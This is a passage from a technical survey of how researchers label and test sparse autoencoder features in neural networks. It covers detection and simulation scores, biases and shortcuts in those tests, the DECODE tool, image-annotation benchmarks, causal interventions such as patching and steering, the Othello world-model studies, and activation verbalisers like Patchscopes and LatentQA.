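If a judge correctly classifies 46 of the active passages and 43 of the inactive ones, the label scores 0.89. Guessing would score about 0.5. When a test contains unequal numbers of active and inactive passages, researchers can instead use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds.

The simulation score, which OpenAI used, needs a prediction for every token. It is the correlation between the true activations *a*ₜ and the simulated ones *â*ₜ, taken over all the tokens in all the test passages:

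$$S_{\text{simulation}} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A bar over a symbol stands for its average. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the simulated ones are 2, 0, 0 and 6, the score is about 0.94. Doubling every simulated value wouldn't change the score, so the simulator only needs to match the pattern of the true activations, not their scale.

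A third test, called fuzzing, lies between these two. The judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

### What a high score leaves open

Suppose one interpreter labels a feature "the Golden Gate Bridge" and another labels it "the Golden Gate Bridge or the red suspension bridge in Lisbon". One text in 10,000 is about the Lisbon bridge, and the labels agree on all the others. The chance that a random test of 1,000 texts includes none about Lisbon is

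$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

So about 90 per cent of such tests contain no text that could decide between the labels. A test would need about 30,000 texts to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. And one such text in a test of 1,000 changes the score by only 0.001, so one mistake by the judge could cancel its effect.

The standard test does better than this in one respect, because the feature is active on half of its passages. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and one in 10,000 mentions the Lisbon bridge. If the feature is active on both, about one active passage in eleven is about the Lisbon bridge, so a sample of 50 will almost certainly include some, and the narrower label will fail on them. If the feature is inactive on the Lisbon bridge, the broader label is wrong, but only inactive passages about that bridge can show this.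 A random sample of 50 inactive passages has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including any, so the broader label will nearly always score as well as the correct one.

Such tests are therefore much better at catching labels that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) credits Ma and colleagues with giving a formal account of this bias in 2025.

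Testing more passages about Lisbon would show how the feature responds, but not what it refers to. Only a label that matches every activation can get a perfect score, so the disjunction problem arises again. The score also can't distinguish a feature that refers to the bridge from one that refers to writing about it, because the judge will make the same predictions from "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge".

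A high score isn't a very good guide to a feature's effects either. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between an SAE's average label score and how well its latents steered a model.

### Labels for random directions and untrained networks

A high detection score doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own units, because an SAE with nearly random directions can score almost as well as an ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2, using 200 latents from each SAE. In one version, they gave each latent a random decoder direction and let training move it only slightly. The average detection score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

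The latents were less random than this result may suggest. The rule allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Training could also adjust the encoder freely, and the encoder determines which passages activate a latent. The labeller and the judge use only those passages, so they never directly test the nearly random direction.

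When the team instead fixed the encoder at random values and trained the activation thresholds and the decoder, about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. That is a large drop, although it is perhaps surprising that so many random combinations of activations have a describable pattern.

A test on artificial data shows more clearly what the scores can miss. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the generated directions occurred independently of one another, which real ones presumably don't.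 But they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations quite well from the wrong directions, in which case a labeller would be describing the SAE's directions rather than the network's.

Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead of the SAE, training SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, the labels' overall scores were similar to those for trained models, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies.

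Different words produce different activations even in an untrained network, so a latent might respond to one particular word, and a label that names the word will accurately predict the latent's activity. But the network has learned nothing about that word. According to a historical theory of content, no feature of an untrained network refers to anything, however well its label scores.

### One label for a hundred features

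A label can also fit its feature well and fit many others too. McCann studied 722 latents from two language models for which experts had written labels by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 latents, spread over 18 places in the two models. (The paper's counts for the separate models add up to slightly more than 722, so the exact figures may be a little off.)

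McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Picking out one latent from 722 takes about 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to not knowing which of about seven latents the label belongs to.

Whether repeated labels are a fault depends on what a label is for. If a label should describe what a feature represents, two features can correctly have the same one, just as two gauges can both show the amount of fuel. A network might well represent plural nouns in several layers. McCann accepts that some repetition may be harmless, but also proposes dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it. Because 101 features share the label for plural nouns, its score would be divided by 101 even if the label were accurate for all of them.

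The experts' notes are more worrying, because they record differences in how the latents respond that the labels omit. They describe some of the "plural nouns" latents as active in algebra, some in scientific and coding contexts, and some in several languages. The study shows how much detail even careful people leave out when they describe a feature in about three words. It doesn't show that labels fit unrelated features equally well, because McCann didn't run any automatic scoring and the latents that share a label are mostly related.

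### High scores without reading the label

Chen found that the way researchers build their tests can reveal the answers. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their labels, had stored 1,001 runs of the fuzzing test on 500 random latents from a small language model. The software had cut most of the active passages to 17 tokens centred on the strongest activation, so in 91.3 per cent of them the peak was on the ninth token. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the words of the passage, while the language models that judged the labels reached 0.838.

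Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, guessing which version had produced them. If the software had placed the marks in the inactive passages at random, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the judges. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scores 0.969 wherever they were placed.

OpenAI's data from 2023 has a different flaw. For each neuron, the file lists the five most activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none anywhere else gives an average simulation score of 0.227 over Chen's 400 neurons, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't shown the passages in this order, so it can't have used the order to make its predictions. The comparison still shows that a simulator can get a respectable score by identifying which passages activate a neuron, without identifying which words in them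 do so.

The judges may not have used these shortcuts. They usually answered correctly when the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, though each judge saw only 16 such items. Chen also did not find that the shortcuts changed which features scored best, but this test covered only 49 features and one judge.

A fairer test uses passages taken from random points in ordinary text and compares the right labels with shuffled ones, where each feature gets a label written for another. On such passages, Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels contain information about their own features, even though these scores are much lower than those usually quoted for detection or fuzzing. The two kinds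 of score aren't directly comparable, because chance is 0 for simulation, which is scored by correlation, and 0.5 for detection and fuzzing, which are scored by accuracy.

### Diagnosing bad labels with DECODE

A low score can mean either that the labeller described a good feature badly or that the feature had no pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people tell these cases apart. They applied it to all 16,384 latents of an SAE for a larger Gemma 2 model. Three language models wrote labels for each latent, and the tool displayed the labels, the phrases they agreed on, their scores and 20 activating passages.

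Three researchers each spent about two hours with the tool and assigned between 85 and 106 latents to a final category by hand. A classifier trained on each researcher's decisions then sorted the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Share of latents, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the activating passages | 51%, 46%, 45% |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 43%, 45%, 46% |
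| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in spelling or word form | 0.4%, 7%, 5% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a pattern in topic or tone | 4%, 1%, 4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | under 1% each |

To check the results, Kim and colleagues prepared a reference answer for each of the 233 latents that at least one researcher had sorted by hand. A rule that applied simple cut-offs to the scores classified 58 per cent of the noisy latents as well explained and only 10 per cent as noisy. The researchers correctly classified between 67 and 87 per cent as noisy. The rule's cut-off for the average score was 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter rule might have accepted fewer noisy latents.

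The percentages for the whole SAE are less reliable, because most of them come from the classifiers, which did badly on the 233 latents. Their F1 scores were between 0.23 and 0.29, where 1 is complete agreement with the reference answers, while the researchers' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The reference answers aren't an independent standard either, because one of the paper's authors settled them after reading suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8. Still, all three researchers concluded that the main problem was latents without a pattern, not poor descriptions of good latents.

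One latent was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second latent. Someone who looked only at the first latent's activating passages could easily label it "words beginning with 'sta'", since none of those passages would reveal the exception. If two of the 100 passages in a detection test contained "state" and no other word beginning with "sta", the exception would lower the label's score by only two points out of 100. The researcher noticed it by looking at the two latents side by side.

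### Comparing latents with human annotations

Annotated pictures avoid some of these problems, because people annotated them without looking at any feature or label. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a collection of bird photographs with notes on 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and a collection of everyday scenes with a list of the objects in each. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models and looked for latents that matched each annotation.

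Their measure of a match is the F1 score. If a latent is active on TP pictures that have the attribute and on FP pictures that don't, and is inactive on FN pictures that do, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The earlier feature, which was active on a hundred horses and five cows at night, scores 200/205, or about 0.98, for the annotation "horse". The five cows count as errors only because of which annotations are on the list. If someone added "horse or cow at night", the feature would match it perfectly.

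An SAE may divide one attribute among several latents, perhaps with one for stripes and one for bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore use up to three latents to represent an attribute, and count the attribute as present if any of them is active. They choose the latents one at a time, each time adding the one that best covers the pictures the earlier ones missed. These groups matched the annotations better than single latents did.

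The measure also gives trained SAEs clearly higher scores than untrained ones, which several other measures fail to do. Untrained SAEs with more latents get better matches by chance, so the team subtracts an untrained SAE's score before comparing SAEs of different sizes.

A good match could still depend on something that often accompanies the attribute, like the snow in the photographs of wolves. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. In synCUB, an image generator edits a photograph of a bird so that, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted but the bird's pose and the background stay the same. In synCOCO, the generator removes one kind of object from a scene, such as an umbrella. The team checked the edited pictures with a classifier and by eye.

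For the attribute that the edit adds, each pair counts as 1 if the matching latents become active, −1 if they become inactive and 0 if nothing changes. Let Δ_add be the average over all pairs, and Δ_rem the corresponding average for the attribute that the edit removes. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the right latents become active in 60 per cent of the pairs and inactive in 50 per cent, and none change the wrong way, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1 out of a possible 2. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

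Some matches that looked good on the annotations alone looked worse when tested on the paired pictures. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on the paired pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. With the everyday scenes, SAEs that matched the annotations better were no more likely to do well on the pairs.

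This is probably the best evidence so far that particular latents respond to the attributes in their labels and not to something that usually accompanies those attributes. It doesn't show that a latent refers to spotted birds rather than spotted patches of pixels, since every edit changes both. As Klotz and colleagues point out, the results can only be as good and as detailed as the annotations.

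### Harder tests

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label by how well it could expose a mistake. The weakest evidence is a selection of passages that activate the feature and fit the label. Correct predictions on new passages are stronger evidence, and correct predictions on passages chosen to be difficult are stronger still.

A *hard negative* is an input that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the feature. For the label "the Golden Gate Bridge or the bridge in Lisbon", a tester who suspects the label is too broad can write ten passages about Lisbon to check. A random sample would need about 100,000 texts to contain ten such passages. One of the researchers who used DECODE wanted to test latents this way, by typing new text into a box to see whether the latent became active.

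In counterexample-guided revision, the labeller repeatedly looks for passages on which the label predicts wrongly, rewrites the label to fit them, and tests it again. For the latent that responds to words beginning with "sta", a few passages about state governments would be enough to add the exception. Adversarial testing goes further and searches for inputs designed to make the label fail. These methods make a label more accurate about what activates the feature, but an interpreter who corrects every mismatch will also write the feature's errors into its label.

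The tester must also think of Lisbon in the first place. McCann suggests a way round this, which is to take the difficult cases from other features. For a feature *f*, the tester finds several features *g* that are active on many of the same texts. The judge then compares a text *t*⁺ that activates only *f* with a text *t*⁻ that activates only *g*. If J(*t*) is the probability that the judge, given *f*'s label, assigns to *f* being active on text *t*, the discrimination score is

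$$S_{\text{disc}} = \text{average over } g \text{ of } \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

A label that fits *f* and its neighbours equally well scores about 0.5. Comparing the latent for "sta" with the latent for "state" this way would reveal the exception without anyone guessing it first. McCann estimates that the test would cost about 32 times as much as ordinary detection and hasn't yet tried it.

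### What comes from the feature and what from the labeller

The feature determines which inputs activate it and how strongly. The interpreter chooses the labeller, the collection of texts or pictures, and the sample to show the labeller. The labeller then words the label.

All of these affect the result. Chen cites a 2021 paper in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of a unit depend on the data that researchers search for its strongest activations. If a collection contains no text about Lisbon, no label drawn from it will mention Lisbon. Chen also cites a 2026 study in which van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of texts and examples changed the scores more than the type of SAE did. Showing the labeller only the strongest activations tends to produce a narrower label than showing it the full range, as with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

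Chen's shuffled labels give a rough measure of how much the score depends on the feature. Giving each label to another feature lowers the score from 0.331 to 0.013, so nearly all of the original score must have depended on the match between label and feature. But this is evidence only for the part of a label that affects the judge's predictions. Choosing "the Golden Gate Bridge" over "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't affect those predictions, so the labeller's choice reflects how people usually talk, not anything measured in the network.

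Changing the labeller while keeping the feature the same is one way to estimate how much the labeller contributes to a label. Kim and colleagues did this with three language models. Wording that all three share is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But the models were trained on similar kinds of text and have similar vocabularies, so they may all give a familiar description that is slightly wrong. The judge usually shares that vocabulary too. In DECODE, one model wrote some of the labels and judged all of them.

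This can happen to human labellers too. One of the three researchers read the models' descriptions before looking at the passages. One latent was described as "missing", and the researcher at first found few matches and decided that the labels needed revision. On a closer look, the researcher saw that the passages did express absence, but in phrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained".

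People could recognise that pattern because they already have a concept of something missing. The researchers assigned nearly half of the latents to the category for features with no coherent pattern. Many of these may be noise, but a pattern that neither the researchers nor the language models could describe would also have looked like noise and been put in that category.

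## Labels tested by intervening on the network

Suppose a network draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty layers draw an animal from those numbers. The drawing layers have no separate procedure for each animal, so if someone set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data had never included unicorns.

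Suppose researchers train an SAE on activations from the drawing layers, using requests for hundreds of animals. The SAE would probably learn one latent for giraffes and another for elephants, because a single active latent is the sparsest way to describe a giraffe's fifty values. A larger dictionary might add a latent for fat giraffes. The label "giraffe" would predict its latent's activity almost perfectly, even though the network uses attributes such as furriness and tail length to draw the animal.

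Language models may be less prone to this problem because they perform many different tasks. An SAE for such a model has to cover Latin grammar, computer code and everything else with one dictionary, so it might use fifty latents for the drawing variables instead of a thousand for kinds of animal. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular latent. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens.

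### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers mainly use three interventions. If *a* is a feature's activity on some input, they replace it with a new value *ã*:

| Intervention | New value | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | *ã* = 0, or an average value | The feature's ordinary activity affected the output on this input |
| Activation patching | *ã* = the activity on another input | The difference in activity can produce a difference in output |
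| Steering | *ã* = *a* + α, for some chosen α | Extra activity is enough to change the output |

Activation patching is another name for the interchange intervention used to test causal abstractions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. If copying a component's activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

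Each method can mislead. Ablation may have no effect because another component, normally inactive, takes over. The two inputs used in patching may differ in more than the property the label names. Steering can push activity to a level that never occurs naturally.

The "giraffe" latent would also pass some of these tests. Its decoder direction is roughly the pattern of fifty values for a giraffe, so steering with it would make any drawing look more like a giraffe, and ablating it would spoil drawings of giraffes. The direction would have these expected effects even if the network didn't treat "giraffe" as a single variable. A researcher could show that it doesn't by changing tail length alone and getting an otherwise normal giraffe with a short tail.

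Joshi and colleagues warn against drawing similarly broad conclusions about safety. If some activations predict that a chatbot will refuse a request, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from them. If changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher can conclude that they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against a new way of tricking the chatbot.

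### The Othello network

The best-known test of a label by intervention involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in Othello. The training data was 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was written as a list of squares such as "C4", with no rules, colours or pictures of the board. After training, the model's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The team also trained a model on data with no games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error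 rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it couldn't have been relying on memorised games.

The team then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Non-linear probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended on what the network had learned and not only on the probes' own ability to compute the board.

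To test whether the model used this information, the team adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, which changes which moves are legal. They then compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model was not trained on any game that led to such a board, so this is strong evidence that it computes moves from something like a board.

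Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes for the new labels were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, while linear probes for black and white never did better than 75 per cent.

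A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. Suppose the activations encode *m* and *t* separately, and a linear probe calculates the score *wm* + *ut* + *b*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases in which the disc is black require

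$$w + u + b > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w - u + b > 0$$

Adding these gives *b* > 0. The two cases in which it is white require

$$w - u + b < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w + u + b < 0$$

Adding these gives *b* < 0, which is a contradiction. A non-linear probe can get round this by multiplying *m* by *t*.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern and offers a reason for it. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, so the model does not need to track which are black and which are white.

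Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner more simply, by adding the vector for "mine" to the activations at each layer. The predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors, down from 2.72. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. They also found components that attend only to every other move, which is what a model would need to tell one player's moves from the other's.

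The first set of interventions supported "black" and "mine" equally well. When Black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning one of "yours" into one of "mine", so both labels predict the same legal moves. They predict different results if a researcher adds the *same* vector on both players' turns. A vector for "black" should always produce a black disc, while a vector for "mine" should produce a black disc on Black's turn and a white one on White's. The low error rate with a single vector therefore favours "mine", assuming that the test positions included turns for both players. "Belongs to the player about to move" would be more accurate than "mine", since the model isn't playing for either side.

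The better label doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move, its activations often contain the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may be using a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has discs around it. But changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model apparently uses the board even when it has another way to find legal moves.

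Other networks seem to learn a board representation too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar board features.

### Labels based on outputs

The Othello researchers knew which effects to look for because they knew the rules. For an unfamiliar latent, an interpreter can instead start from its effects and write a label to fit them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. One amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens become more or less likely. The other doesn't run the model at all. It takes the feature's direction **v** and applies the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

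$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix *W*ᵤ converts it into scores. In both methods, a language model then writes a label from the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses.

The team compared these labels with ordinary ones, which come from the passages that activate a feature. In one test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the other test, a judge read three sets of texts, each written by the network while the team amplified a different feature. The label passed if the judge could use it to pick the set that came from amplifying the labeled feature. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

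Ordinary labels usually did better on the test of inputs, and labels based on outputs usually did better on the test of outputs, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best overall. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a label that neither observation would have led to alone.

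The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. The labels were similar for 41 per cent of the latents and had no clear relation for 13 per cent. For the rest, one label was a more general version of the other, or the two described different parts of what the latent does. Disagreement may be more common overall, because the comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests.

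The tokens a feature promotes can also help find inputs that activate it when it seemed to be silent. One team took features that had never been active in a large collection of text and wrote prompts using the tokens they promote. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer adds to. They activated only 9 per cent of those from MLP layers, the blocks inside each layer that transform the activations without mixing information between tokens.

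According to theories such as Millikan's, the user of a representation determines its content. If so, the effects of intervening on a feature are better evidence of what it refers to than the inputs that activate it. But these are still effects on the words a model writes. A feature that makes a model more likely to write "war" might refer to wars or to a common figure of speech, or it might only help with spelling and grammar.

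### When good predictors have little effect

Researchers usually choose which latents to steer by looking for ones whose activity correlates with the behaviour they want to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which this approach fails. Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9 per cent. Ablating the latent ranked first for association with the right answer made almost no difference, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3 per cent. The team picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

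A network with two activations that are always equal illustrates the underlying difficulty. If the network's output is the second activation, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing only the first has no effect. If the output is the first activation instead, the recorded activations and outputs are identical, but changing the first activation now changes the output by the same amount. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data can't determine the size or sign of the effect without further assumptions about the network.

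Researchers can get the missing information from the network itself. The gradient ∇*F* gives the rate at which an output *F* changes as each activation **h** changes. For a small change Δ, the average effect is therefore roughly

$$\alpha = \text{average of } \Delta(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{h})$$

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from gradients got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and predictions from probes in 17 to 35 per cent. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage because they read only the last token, while many of the latents were active only on earlier tokens, and because the team counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Gradients no longer predicted most effects well when the team steered a latent at five times its highest recorded activity, which is half the multiple used in the "Golden Gate Bridge"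 demonstration.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, seem to reach a different conclusion about gradients. They used several methods, two of them based on gradients, to rank an SAE's latents by importance for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They then steered each latent and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The methods agreed quite well with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80), but their correlations with the measured effects were below 0.3, and they predicted the direction of the effects no better than chance.

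The two results are compatible because the gradients came from different models. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed applied their methods to a separate classifier that they had trained on the latents, so their rankings show which latents affect that classifier's output. Agreement among several methods is weak evidence for a label if they all explain the same separate model instead of the network itself.

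Checking an SAE as a whole doesn't establish what its latents do either. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives a way to certify that an SAE preserves a model's predictions, but it explicitly does not cover the meaning or causal role of single latents.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can even create the effect that it seems to discover. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden activations and simply returns its input *x*:

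$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

Researchers often patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. If **v** is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

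$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Let A be 5 and B be 1, and let **v** be (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two activations and ignores the third. The formula adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by making the variation in the first activation switch on the second, which is otherwise dormant. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that **v** carries the input.

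Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave some milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier research had shown that it relies on the position of the repeated name, "John". The team searched one MLP layer for a direction that seemed to encode this position. Patching along it from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 47 per cent, measured in log-odds. When they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Copying *all* of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, even after they removed the part that later computation ignores.

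Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these effects reflect how networks distribute information and are not illusions. They point out that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-activation network, removing the ignored part of the third activation's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

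That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. The suspect direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial here because rotating the three activations would swap the two directions' roles.

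The evidence from GPT-2 is better because it includes the result for the whole layer. If the layer normally passed on the position of the name, replacing all of its activations should have weakened the preference for "Mary". The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch along one direction might have disturbed only one of them, but Makelov and colleagues think so many layers are unlikely to contain such pairs. Patching the whole component is an easy precaution for anyone who uses a patch along one direction to support a label.

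### From a role to a referent

If an intervention avoids all these problems, as the ones on the Othello network seem to, we know the feature's role, meaning what activates it and how it affects later computation. In the Othello network, one feature is active when the player about to move owns the disc on E6, and it helps determine which moves the model predicts. It is less clear that the feature refers to a disc, because a program generated the training games and there were no discs. The feature might refer to a position in an abstract game, or only to a pattern in lists of moves.

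Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on games that people had actually played in championships. Suppose that this version has a feature with the same role. Researchers could run the same interventions on both networks and get the same results, even if only one of the features refers to discs. Whether the features differ in this way depends on whether the source of the training data helps determine reference, which is a question for a theory of content.

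Joshi and colleagues agree that interventions can't determine what a feature means, which they think requires counterfactual evidence about what would have happened with the same input if something had been different. Such evidence would rule out some labels. For example, if positive reviews in the data are always about films, a researcher needs to know whether a feature would still have been active if the same review had been negative. But the answer would still be a fact about which inputs activate the feature, and the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" could both fit all such facts.

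We therefore need another premise to infer what a feature refers to from its role in the network. Harding's tests supply one by stipulating the network's task, and teleosemantics does so by appealing to what training selected. For Othello, we could say that a feature refers to whatever condition it has to track for the model to predict legal moves. The interventions then support "the player about to move owns the disc on E6" over "the disc on E6 is black". They don't help us decide whether the feature refers to a plastic disc or a position in an abstract game, because the same moves are legal in either case.

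## Labels read out in words by a language model

A language model turns activations into words whenever it writes an answer, so researchers have tried to make it describe the activations themselves. A verbaliser is a language model that does this, usually a copy of the model under study. It can describe the network's state on a single token, unlike a labeller that compares the passages on which a feature is active.

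### Putting an activation into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, got descriptions from ordinary models without any extra training. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They ran a model on a text containing, for example, the word "CEO", and recorded the activations for that word at one layer.
2. They ran the model on another prompt, which gave examples of words being repeated and ended with a question mark as a placeholder.
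3. They replaced the placeholder's activations with the recorded ones and let the model continue writing.

If the model then writes "CEO", the later layers could recover the word from the activations. Other prompts, such as "Tell me facts about X" with the activations in place of X, extract other information. On twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the method clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

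Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a language model describe the activations at the last word of "Alexander the Great", taken from successive layers. The descriptions were of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. They warn that the layers after the patch can add information of their own, so the early layers did not necessarily represent Great Britain. If someone patches the activations for "France" into "The capital of X is" and gets "Paris", the later layers may have supplied the capital. Similarly, an early activation that carried only the word "Great" might lead to "Great Britain" because the phrase is common.

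### Training on questions and answers

Nothing in that method rewards a model for describing activations correctly. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, added a training signal. They put an instruction in front of a message, had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction, and recorded the target model's activations on the message. They then inserted these activations into a copy of the model and trained the copy to give GPT's answers. If *q* is the question, **h** the activations and *a*₁, *a*₂, … the tokens of the answer, the usual loss for such training is

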